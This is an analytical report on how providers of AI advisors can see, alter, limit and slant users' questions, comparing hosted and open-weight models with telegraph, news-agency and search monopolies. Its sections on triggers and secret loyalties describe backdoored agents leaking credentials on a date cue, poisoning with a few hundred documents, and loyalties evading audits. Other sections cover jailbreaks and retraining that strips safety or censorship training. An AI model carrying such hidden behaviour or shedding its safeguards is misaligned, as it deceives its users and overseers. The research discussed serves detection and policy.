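| Shared server with eight 96 GB cards | $150,000 | 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion active | 588 tokens a second, if the cards divide the work perfectly | $6 |

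The laptop figure overstates the cost, since most people who would do this need a laptop anyway. If the tenant's only added expense is $400 for more memory, her cost falls to about $14 per million tokens. The server costs about $43 a year for each member, not counting the wages of whoever maintains it.

Hosted services charge separately for the text they read and the text they write. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the prices for written text for the closed models below, and IT之家 lists them for the open-weight models.

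| Hosted model | Weights | Price per million tokens written | Cost of 7.3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40 | $292 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $10 | $73 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $10 | $73 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $4.40 | $32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $0.60 | $4 |

The workstation costs $1,500 a year before electricity. To beat the price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it would have to generate about 24 billion tokens, which would take more than nine years of nonstop use at 80 tokens a second. The hosted model is also better than anything the workstation can run. Against Fable 5.2, the workstation pays for itself after about 150 million tokens. The tenant would need 20 years to use that many, but somebody who kept the workstation busy with coding for seven hours a day would need under three months, if the weaker model were good enough.

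Prices per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models inside coding tools in July, the open-weight Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, nearly as much as the closed GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and more than four times as much as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. AISI found larger savings in its hacking tests. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

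### Why sharing is cheaper

The workstation in this example generates the tenant's 20,000 daily tokens in about four minutes, so she pays for a whole machine and uses 0.3 percent of its capacity. The thousand people on the shared server use 23 percent of its capacity. If the server had 4,000 members, the cost would fall below $2 per million tokens, but many of them would ask questions in the evening and some would have to wait.

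Shared machines also produce more tokens each time they read the weights. Through batching, the processor can use each weight it fetches to compute tokens for several people before fetching the next. A card that can read the 13.5 GB model 133 times a second gives a single user at most 133 tokens a second, but it could give 23 users up to 133 each, or about 3,000 in total. Context memory limits the number of users to 23, assuming each conversation has 4,000 tokens and takes 0.8 GB of the 18.5 GB left on the card. In practice, the processor's speed may set a lower limit.

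A large provider can batch requests from many users, but batching does little for one person with one conversation. The provider can also keep its machines busy around the clock because its users live in different time zones. These advantages would remain if memory became cheap again, so hosted advice will probably stay cheaper per token than local advice of the same quality. The tenant may still accept the extra cost if her questions are sensitive and a small model answers them well. A library, union or city could also run the shared server, but its users would have to trust whoever operated it.

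### Whether a fixed lag matters more as advice improves

In the toy model from the first section, a provider's room for slant is the quality advantage of its advisor plus the cost of switching. If the alternative is always L months behind, and the value of the best advice grows by g each month, then

room for slant = g × L + s

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If open-weight models had stayed exactly four months behind throughout, the gap in points would now be nearly twice as large as it was before April 2024.

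Test scores don't directly measure the value of the advice to the tenant, and that value could grow in several ways. If it doubles every year, a home model four months behind the hosted advisor always gives her about a fifth less value. With the hosted advisor worth 100, 200 and then 400 in successive years, and s at 5, the room for slant is about 26, then 46, then 88. With a 12-month lag, it would be 55, 105 and 205.

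Many questions have a limit to how good the answer can be. Once a home model gives a tenant a complete and correct account of the deposit rules, a superhuman hosted advisor can add very little. The provider's room to slant its advice then shrinks toward a limit set by the cost and effort of switching to the home model. For this kind of advice, a fixed lag between home and hosted models matters less every year. Such questions probably make up much of what the public asks today.

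Advice for a contest is different because its value depends on what the other side has. A chess program from ten years ago can beat any human player but will still lose to the newest program. If a landlord's lawyer negotiates with the best hosted advisor and the tenant relies on a model from last year, she may do worse even if her model is better than any human lawyer. The same applies to investing, litigation and defending a computer system. In such contests, a lag of a few months could decide the outcome however good both advisors were, so the people involved would have the strongest reason to accept a provider's slant.

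All these cases assume that companies keep releasing open weights. A developer that thought a model too dangerous to publish could keep it closed, and a government could require it to. AISI points out that nobody can recall released weights and that people can remove their safeguards. If releases stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. In the doubling example, an open-weight model worth 79 at the start would still be worth 79 two years later, when the hosted advisor was worth 400. The provider's room for slant would then be about 326 instead of 88.

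## What open weights take out of the provider's hands

Most of a provider's control over a model comes from operating it. A tenant who runs an open-weight model on her own computer therefore avoids most of that control, though she usually gets weaker advice.

### The four powers on her own machine

The developer cannot see her questions. A downloaded model is a file of numbers, and the software that runs it works offline, so she could turn off her Wi-Fi and still ask about the boiler. But her laptop may save the chats, and the police could find them there, much as the FBI found Bradley Heppner's documents when it searched his home.

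The developer cannot change the answers of a model that a user downloads and runs herself. The user can write the system prompt, no router passes her questions to a weaker model, and the weights stay the same, so she can keep using this version if the next one flatters her.

Nobody can remotely end a person's access to a model they have downloaded. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o because only OpenAI held the weights, and Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days because Anthropic could switch it off. Officials who wanted to withdraw a downloaded model would have to find every copy.

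The developer can still steer users to some extent, because any slant it trained into the weights comes with the download. But it does not know who is using the model, so it cannot give a tenant a different slant from her landlord's. It also cannot add a slant in the last days before an election, the timing that tripled the votes moved in the earlier estimate.

### Several hosts for one model

Many people will not buy the hardware to run a model themselves, and the strongest open-weight models need a server anyway. In *the demonization of deepseek*, Hartford distinguishes three situations and accuses a US government report of blurring them. Questions typed into the app run by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, go to servers in China. A downloaded copy of the model sends nothing anywhere. If another company hosts the model, privacy depends on that company, not DeepSeek.

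A host has the same access to the tenant's questions as any provider, and it can add a system prompt or close her account. But anyone with enough hardware can become a host. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on cloud chips for its own tests and checked its set-up by reproducing a benchmark score that DeepSeek had published.

In the toy model of slant, two hosts that serve identical weights offer advice of the same quality, q. Let b₀ be what the tenant loses from a slant in the weights, and b what she loses from any slant the host adds. She stays with her host as long as

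q − b₀ − b ≥ q − b₀ − s

which simplifies to b ≤ s. A host can slant the advice only by as much as the trouble of switching, even if the model is superhuman. If her app lets her change hosts by editing one setting, that is close to nothing. As before, this assumes that she can see the slant, but open weights also make a host's changes easier to detect, since auditors can compare its answers with a trusted copy's.

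The other term, b₀, cancels out. Every host passes on the developer's slant, so competition between hosts does nothing to reduce it.

| Power | Developer's own service | One of several hosts | Her own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The developer | The host she chose | Nobody else, unless she uses web search or someone gets into the machine |
| Changing | The developer, at any time | The host, though she can compare it with others | Only she can |
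| Limiting | The developer | The host, but others can serve her | Nobody, remotely |
| Steering | Adjustable, even for one user | The slant in the weights, plus any the host adds | The slant in the weights |

### What DeepSeek trained into R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and anyone can compare the downloaded model with the company's own service. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite the official app's answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The downloaded model doesn't include those filters, but much of the censorship is in the weights themselves.

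In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o about sensitive topics drawn from an archive of articles censored in China. They kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored but none of three other models treated as unsafe. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, and in the rest it refused.

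The researchers chose these questions because they were censored, so the total does not show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions into other languages, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

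The tenant could not run the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and these censored their answers to only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the same questions. Their training data probably contained few censored examples. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

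Other effects of R1's training may pass to the smaller models more easily. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the raw R1 weights produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27.2 percent when the system prompt included the irrelevant detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried 121 such combinations and chose this one as its example, so the typical effect is probably smaller. A 70-billion-weight model distilled from R1 often showed stronger biases than R1.

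R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Sometimes its reasoning contained a full plan for the software, followed by a one-line refusal. Qiu and colleagues had seen something similar on DeepSeek's own service, where R1's answers left out points its reasoning had raised. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so training must explain at least part of this behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not teach R1 to write bad code on purpose, and suspects the bad code is a side effect of political training.

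Users can undo some of this themselves. Naseh and colleagues recovered full answers to 97.86 percent of the censored questions by writing the first few words of R1's reasoning for it. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and its version censored none of the 10,030 questions. But an uncensored model can still be wrong about the censored subjects. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's recovered answers more accurate than the Perplexity version's 58 percent of the time. It also marked as an error the Perplexity version's description of the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

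### Slants in other open models

NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, is about as censored as R1 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-speaking reviewer could therefore approve a model that is much more censored for Chinese speakers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions and found that those from China refused more often and were less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology is not the only cause, although their comparison cannot prove that regulation is responsible.

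Models from developers outside China also carry a viewpoint. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed by region of origin, and American models differed from one another on progressive values. A tenant can compare several downloaded models from different countries, which is safer than trusting any one of them.

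### Triggers and secret loyalties

Comparing answers works for slants that show up in ordinary use, but it can miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that training ties to a particular cue, called a trigger, and that otherwise stays dormant. *SilentCall* (2026) reports on an AI agent whose trigger was the year in the system's date. When the trigger was present, the agent sent out login credentials, but its visible reply stayed the same. A developer could use a date in the same way to make a slant appear just before an election, even if the model file never changes.

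A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, because it makes a model covertly serve one person or organization. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that today's models are not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind, which would involve scheming on that party's behalf across many situations. Simple backdoors are already practical, and someone other than the developer can plant them. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion weights.

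Auditors have had mixed success in finding hidden behaviour in models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes results from a Microsoft scanner that searches the weights for triggers, and *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports on a published scanner tested on models with no fixed trigger.

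| Test | What the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | Right in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best tool | Right in 58.0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Scripted prompts, without the politician's name | Found in 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Scripted prompts, with the politician's name | Found in 17% at most |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights of models with a fixed trigger and output | 36 of 41 found, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
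| *Localize-and-Detect* | The weights of models without a fixed trigger | 0 of 18 flagged |

Having the weights helps most when the auditor is looking for a particular phrase, but even then the evidence is limited. A scanner with a false-alarm rate as high as 20 percent would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in twenty. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested about 800 backdoored models and could recover triggers reliably by trying a long list of candidates, but the list already included the correct trigger, which a real auditor would not know. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read a model's internal calculations did worse than the best tools that simply prompted it.

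The most promising check Lamerton and Roger tried was to have another model read samples of the training data. It could pick out poisoned examples even when they were rare, though less precisely. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so people who download the weights cannot run this check. Users of closed models have neither the data nor the weights.

Researchers deliberately gave the models in the table hidden loyalties, so the results show that a loyalty could escape detection, not that any company has planted one. Running a local copy also limits the damage a hidden loyalty can do, because the developer cannot send the model new instructions, and a model on a computer without a connection cannot send information back.

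### What she still depends on

The tenant needs the developer for new models, because her copy will know nothing of a deposit law passed after its training.

Licences matter more to companies that host open-weight models than to a person who runs one on her laptop. A licence can keep a large company from hosting a model for her, but it can't disable her own copy. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and its Llama 4 terms withhold rights from companies based in the European Union.

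When a tenant's local model searches the web, the search engine company sees her queries and chooses which pages the model gets, two powers that the provider of a hosted model would have. She can avoid this by giving the model documents she has picked herself, such as her lease and the tenants' union guide.

Nvidia, which holds more than half the market for the graphics chips used in AI data centres, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would support every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

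The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face run fastest on its own hardware, and expects antitrust scrutiny in the United States and Europe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, quotes his view that the "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI."

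The owner of such a site could remove a model, rank it low in search results or record who downloads it. The owner would have no control over copies that people already have, and developers can publish elsewhere. Tampering is a more common danger. A user can check a download against the developer's published fingerprint, but home users often want a quantized copy made by a volunteer. That copy's fingerprint will not match the original's, so they have to trust the volunteer.

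### The case against releasing weights

The features of open-weight models that protect the tenant from a provider also protect criminals. OpenAI uncovered the Chinese police campaign through one participant's ChatGPT account, but no company could see what the teams did with the open-weight models they ran on their own machines.

Developers also cannot repair open weights after releasing them. Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's classifier after Amazon's researchers found a way around it, and every user got the new version. With a downloaded model, the people who most want to keep a flaw will not update. NIST found that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. That gap reflects how carefully each developer worked, but DeepSeek cannot fix the copies people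 have already downloaded.

Better safeguards on an open-weight model would help only until someone removed them. Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts to stop it from avoiding political subjects, and someone else could use the same kind of retraining to stop a model from refusing requests about weapons. No technique can let users correct a developer's censorship while reliably stopping them from removing the model's safety training.

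This argument gets stronger as models improve. An advisor better than any human expert might give a malicious person as much help as a whole laboratory would. If releasing its weights turned out to be a mistake, nobody could take them back, whereas a provider that abuses its power can at least be sued, regulated or replaced.

### How much risk a release adds

Companies that favour open models say governments should weigh the added risk of each release. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter in July 2026 conceding that developers lose control of released weights but asking for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions. Several signatories would gain from this policy. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Companies that sell access to closed models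 would gain from broad restrictions.

Direct evidence on the risks of open weights is limited, and models have become much more capable since it was gathered. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers retrained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open-weight models could do. A year earlier, a US Commerce Department agency had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future.

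It is fairer to compare a new open-weight model with the best model that nobody monitors, usually the previous open-weight release, than with the best closed model. Attackers may already be able to use a closed model that is several months ahead, but its provider can refuse them, record their requests and call the police. Compared with the previous open-weight release, each new one may add only a small risk, but over a long series these risks can add up to a dangerous level even if no single release looks unreasonable.

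Monitoring is a limited alternative because it only catches people who use monitored services, and skilled groups like the Chinese police teams can use local models for work they want to hide. Open weights also let outsiders find faults. CrowdStrike could show that R1's refusals came from its training because it had the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily separate what the model learned from what a filter added.

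For the tenant's purposes, the benefits of openness outweigh the risks, because models that can explain a deposit dispute can already be downloaded and another one adds almost nothing to what criminals can do. The objection to openness is much stronger for a model with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has.

### Releasing weights after a delay

A developer can compromise by keeping a new model on monitored servers at first and publishing its weights later. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. During the delay, the developer can see how people misuse the model and fix its safeguards, or decide not to publish the weights.

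A firm commitment to release model weights after a fixed delay would also limit how far open models could fall behind. In the earlier example, where the value of the best advice doubles every year, the provider's room for slant after two years was about 326 if open releases stopped and 205 if they lagged by 12 months. It would be about 122 if leading developers released the weights of every model after six months.

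Whether a delay makes the release safer depends on what others do with the time. Software companies could use the hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers got an unmonitored copy. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, and instructions for making a dangerous virus would be nearly as harmful a year later. A developer could leave such material out of the model's training data, or tie the release to a condition, such as a working defence, instead of a date. The provider would then decide when the condition had been met, unless an independent party did.

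## Earlier information monopolies: telegraph, news agencies and search

Companies could see and limit how people used their services long before AI advisors existed, and some could also change or steer what people learned. Telegraph clerks read the messages they sent, news agencies chose which foreign events a country heard about, and search engines decide which page comes first.

### The disputed election of 1876

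By the 1870s Western Union carried most American telegrams. It gave low rates to the Associated Press (AP), a news service that newspapers ran jointly, and in return AP's newspapers did not use rival telegraph companies. The leaders of both organizations leaned Republican.

In November 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden won the popular vote for president by fewer than 250,000 votes out of about 8.5 million, but finished one electoral vote short of a majority. After 16 weeks of dispute, a special commission gave all 20 contested electoral votes to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who won by one vote, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Electoral Commission Decides Presidential Election*.

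Historians broadly agree that on election night in 1876, Republican organizers wired their allies in the doubtful states to hold firm. The historian Ari Hoogenboom writes that the managing editor of the New York Times, a fierce Republican, rushed to party headquarters soon after 6 a.m. with news that AP dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. Party agents then carried money south to influence the boards that certified the count. Congress later demanded telegrams from Western Union's files for its own inquiry, and a few years after the election copies of some of them reached a Republican newspaper. According to American Heritage, these showed that the Democrats had also tried to buy the boards.

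Some popular histories go further and claim that Western Union secretly passed Democratic telegrams to Hayes's side during the dispute itself, and that AP slanted its reports to get him elected. The second claim has some support, because the head of AP's western branch was a close friend of Hayes who had worked for his nomination. It is much harder to show that either company changed the result, since the southern boards were corrupt without their help and the commission split along party lines.

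Both companies kept their dominant positions after the affair, but lost them over the following decades to rival telegraph firms, the telephone and regulation. Regulators treated telegraph companies as common carriers, which must serve anyone who pays, at reasonable rates, without favouring one customer over another. Judges had long applied this rule to ferries and carters. Congress had already required the first transcontinental telegraph to send messages impartially in the order it received them, with priority for the government's own. In 1910 Congress put the whole industry under a federal commission, and the Communications Act of 1934 forbade carriers to reveal a message's contents or even its existence.

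### Britain's cables and the Zimmermann telegram

Common carriage protected customers from telegraph companies, but governments could still cut cables or intercept messages. On August 5, 1914, hours after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's undersea cables. Germany then had to use radio, which anyone could pick up, or neutral countries' cables, many of which ran through Britain.

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the war. He sent the message over a line that the US government had let Germany use for peace talks. The message passed through London, where British naval codebreakers copied it.

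Britain could not publish the telegram without admitting that it read American diplomatic traffic, so its agents obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. US officials got a third from Western Union, which at first objected that the law forbade it to hand over a customer's message. Newspapers printed the story on March 1, Zimmermann admitted it was true, and the United States declared war in April. The full account of how Britain got the telegram took years to come out.

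Britain used both of Farrell and Newman's hub effects when it cut Germany's own cables, which pushed German messages onto lines that Britain could read. A government could do the same with advisors by blocking those whose records it could not get, which would drive users to those whose records it could. Britain's advantage shrank in the 1920s, when shortwave radio let other countries bypass its cables.

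### Thirty years of SHAMROCK

The longest-running case was Project SHAMROCK, in which three telegraph companies gave the US government copies of international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975. It came to light through the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, which described it in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976). RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over nearly everything, while Western Union International mostly supplied selected foreign traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA) never obtained a warrant, and in the program's last years its analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

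Military censors had read international telegrams during the Second World War, and the army wanted to keep its access to foreign governments' messages. When its officers visited New York in August 1945, an ITT official refused to cooperate. The officers won over Western Union, then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed that day, provided the attorney general did not find the plan illegal. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but the executives relied on verbal assurances from the government, which were renewed in 1947 and 1949. In 1948 officials tried to make the arrangement lawful by amending the 1934 Act, but dropped the bill because they didn't want a public debate in the Senate.

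After that, the companies apparently never asked again, and no company official could remember asking whether the NSA read American customers' telegrams. Only a few mid-level managers in each firm knew of the arrangement, and each assumed that somebody had approved it. At first, government staff sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which the NSA could copy and search electronically. The agency could then pick out telegrams by name, and its watch lists included Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements.

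The discovery was partly luck. Snider, in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, recalls that as a young lawyer for the committee he learned nothing useful from the NSA's briefings or its retired staff. The breakthrough came from a list the CIA had made of its own past abuses, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA took months to explain the reference, and did so only after the New York Times had reported on its eavesdropping.

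The committee then argued about whether to name the companies. Snider wanted to protect them because they had acted out of patriotism and received no payment. His superior replied that they owed their customers privacy. The committee published the names in November 1975 over President Ford's objections. Three years later Congress required a court order for much of this kind of surveillance inside the United States.

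SHAMROCK shows that a provider's good intentions may do little to protect its users. The telegraph companies involved had competent lawyers, a clear statute and no financial motive, yet two of them handed over almost every message. Section 605 of the 1934 Act banned disclosure, but the ban could be enforced only if someone outside the arrangement found out about it.

### The ring of news agencies

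News agencies had a different kind of power because they chose what to report. Three European firms dominated the trade from the mid-nineteenth century: Havas in Paris, Wolff in Berlin and Reuters in London. In 1870 they divided the world among themselves. Reuters took the British Empire and much of Asia, Havas took France, southern Europe and later South America, and Wolff took Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. They shared their reports, and each had the sole right to sell the pooled news in its own territory. The Associated Press joined as a junior partner and had to stay out of the others' markets.

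A newspaper in Buenos Aires therefore got most of its foreign news through Paris. Kent Cooper, who later ran AP, complained that Reuters portrayed America to the world as a place of lynchings and bizarre crimes. He was not neutral, since he wanted Reuters's customers, but he also had a more concrete complaint. In 1914 the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* asked AP for a service because Havas would not supply Germany's official war bulletins. AP had to refuse because of its contract with the ring. United Press, an American agency outside the ring, won many of the customers that AP had to turn away.

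The agencies also depended on their governments. From 1869 Prussia gave Wolff priority on the state telegraph in return for influence over the agency's political news, and Havas took subsidies from the French government. Editors knew about the agencies' cartel, but readers could not tell which reports had never reached their newspapers.

The news agencies' ring collapsed in 1934 under pressure from outsiders such as United Press, which sold its news to anyone, and from AP's members, who had grown tired of the restrictions. By then the Nazis had taken control of Wolff.

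AP's bylaws, meanwhile, forbade members to sell news to outsiders and let a member make it very hard for a rival in the same city to join. A new Chicago morning paper would have needed a majority vote of the members and a payment of more than $400,000 to join over a competitor's objection. The Justice Department sued after AP turned down the *Chicago Sun*, and in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court struck down the rules. The majority held that freedom of the press gave publishers no right to combine to keep news from others, and that the public needed information from "diverse and antagonistic sources."

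The narrow remedy left AP whole and free to choose its own stories, but AP could no longer reject applicants because they competed with its members. The remedy did not require any official to judge whether AP's news was fair.

### What a search ranking can do

Search engines choose the order of sources that other people wrote. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested how much that order matters to undecided voters. Their participants used a mock search engine to read about two candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but for some people the pages favouring one candidate came first. The measure was

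shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

According to the published summary, biased search rankings shifted voters' preferences by 20 percent or more in the five experiments. These percentages are relative to a candidate's initial support, so a rise from 50 to 60 supporters among 100 people is a 20 percent shift. The largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, found a shift of 37.1 percent. When the researchers placed a page for the other candidate near the top of the results, some participants showed no awareness of the bias.

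The researchers also calculated which elections such a ranking could decide:

winning margin = share of voters who are undecided and online × shift

The formula works because a 20 percent shift turns an even split into 60–40, a 20-point lead. If 10 percent of all voters are undecided and online, the ranking could reverse a result decided by less than two points.

The formula assumes that all these voters use the biased engine and that nothing else changes their minds. The American participants were also judging an Australian election that most of them knew little about. In India, where participants were deciding how to vote in a real national election, the overall shift was 10.6 percent. Similarly, shifts in the chatbot experiments were smaller on presidential candidates than on an unfamiliar ballot measure.

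Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) replicated the central finding in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. They ran three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39 percent. The replication was not independent, because two of the four researchers had done the original study.

Epstein's larger claims have much weaker support. In ProMarket he wrote that Google has probably been deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. His experiments show how a biased ranking could affect people who see it. They don't show that Google's rankings are biased or that anyone designed them to be. Robertson and other researchers later studied real searches during two American elections and found that the news users chose was more partisan than the news Google showed them.

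### The case against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The US government's case did not depend on slanted results. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) gives one side's account but cites Mehta's findings in detail. Google handled almost 90 percent of American searches in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing handled 6 percent. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on phones and browsers. Users can change a default, but they rarely do, and many don't know they have one.

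About half of American searches went through these exclusive defaults. Google learned from each search what people wanted and which results they clicked, and used this data to improve its ranking. Mehta found that Google had trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data that Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect. The better engine attracted more users, and the advertising revenue they brought in paid for the next round of defaults. Neeva, a rival founded by a former Google executive, built a working search engine but closed within four years, partly because it could not reach users.

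Google disputes this reading. It argues, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that served their users best and earned them the most money.

In September 2025 Mehta decided on remedies that will last six years:

- Google may no longer demand exclusivity. It may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year.
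- It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its index of the web, along with some data on how people use its search engine.
- For five years it must also supply them with search results and text ads, with a limit on how many of their searches can rely on Google's results. The limit starts at 40 percent and falls over time.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. He accepted that a payment ban could increase competition, but feared it would hurt the phone and browser makers who receive the money. He also found continued payments easier to accept because AI companies were in a better financial position to compete with Google than existing search engines. He let AI companies qualify for the data and results because he saw them as a potential threat to Google's dominance and did not want Google to use its unfair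 advantages to hold them back.

Both sides appealed. The Justice Department and the states still want the payment ban. The states argue that Google could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

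The remedies are also late. At an October hearing, Mehta worried that the data-sharing and search-results measures were still not ready (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the committee of experts overseeing them said that AI companies could receive Google's results but not use them for "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on them (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An AI company could then show Google's links, but its advisor could not write an answer from them.

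### What carries over to an advisor

The importance of defaults carries over most directly to AI advisors. A tenant who finds an advisor already installed on her phone may never try another, and her questions could help its provider improve it. People learned of past abuses far more often from subpoenas, lawsuits and other agencies' files than from customers. A telegram looked the same whether or not the NSA had copied it, and a slanted answer from an advisor can also look ordinary.

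Common carriage rules would only partly work for a hosted AI advisor. A regulator could require a provider to accept every customer and give each of them the same model and system prompt, which would stop it from favouring a landlord over a tenant. The rule would need exceptions so that the provider could still ban dangerous users, and it would not prevent a slant that everyone receives. An inspector could check a telegraph company by comparing the message sent with the message delivered, but an advisor's answer has no original to compare it with because the provider's model writes it.

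A remedy for steering in a list of search results may not work for a single answer. In the 2017 experiments, a warning about bias cut the shift from 39 percent to 22.1, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8. Only alternating the pages for each candidate down the list removed the effect completely. Alternation works because different authors write the pages and the engine only arranges them. If a regulator told an advisor's provider to present both sides, the same model would write both, and it could describe one as flatly as the chatbots described the unsponsored books.

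A search page also includes some of the results it ranks low. If the tenant searches for deposit rules, the tenants' union's guide may appear below the landlords' association's, but she can still click on it and a researcher can record its position. If an advisor leaves the guide out, she sees one answer that looks complete. She can ask a follow-up question, which a list of links doesn't allow, but she has to suspect that something is missing, and the same advisor answers her. This difference is shrinking as Google adds AI answers to its search pages, since a searcher who reads only those gets a single answer written by the company that also ranks the links.

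## Switching between providers

The American remedies against Google rest on the assumption that people will leave a poor search engine if they can easily reach a better one. Competition between advisors depends on the same behaviour. The tenant asks two advisors about her deposit, notices that one keeps pushing her toward mediation, and takes her history to the other. If enough people did this, a provider would lose more than it gained by slanting its advice. In the toy model, the most a provider can slant its advice is its advantage in quality plus the difficulty of switching, so a good rival and easy switching both lower that limit.

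### Who uses which advisor

ChatGPT is well ahead of its rivals, but estimates of its lead differ widely. Two estimates use data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives shares of visits to the assistants' websites, and *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that also includes phone apps.

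| Assistant | Website visits, September 2026 | Website and app visits, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
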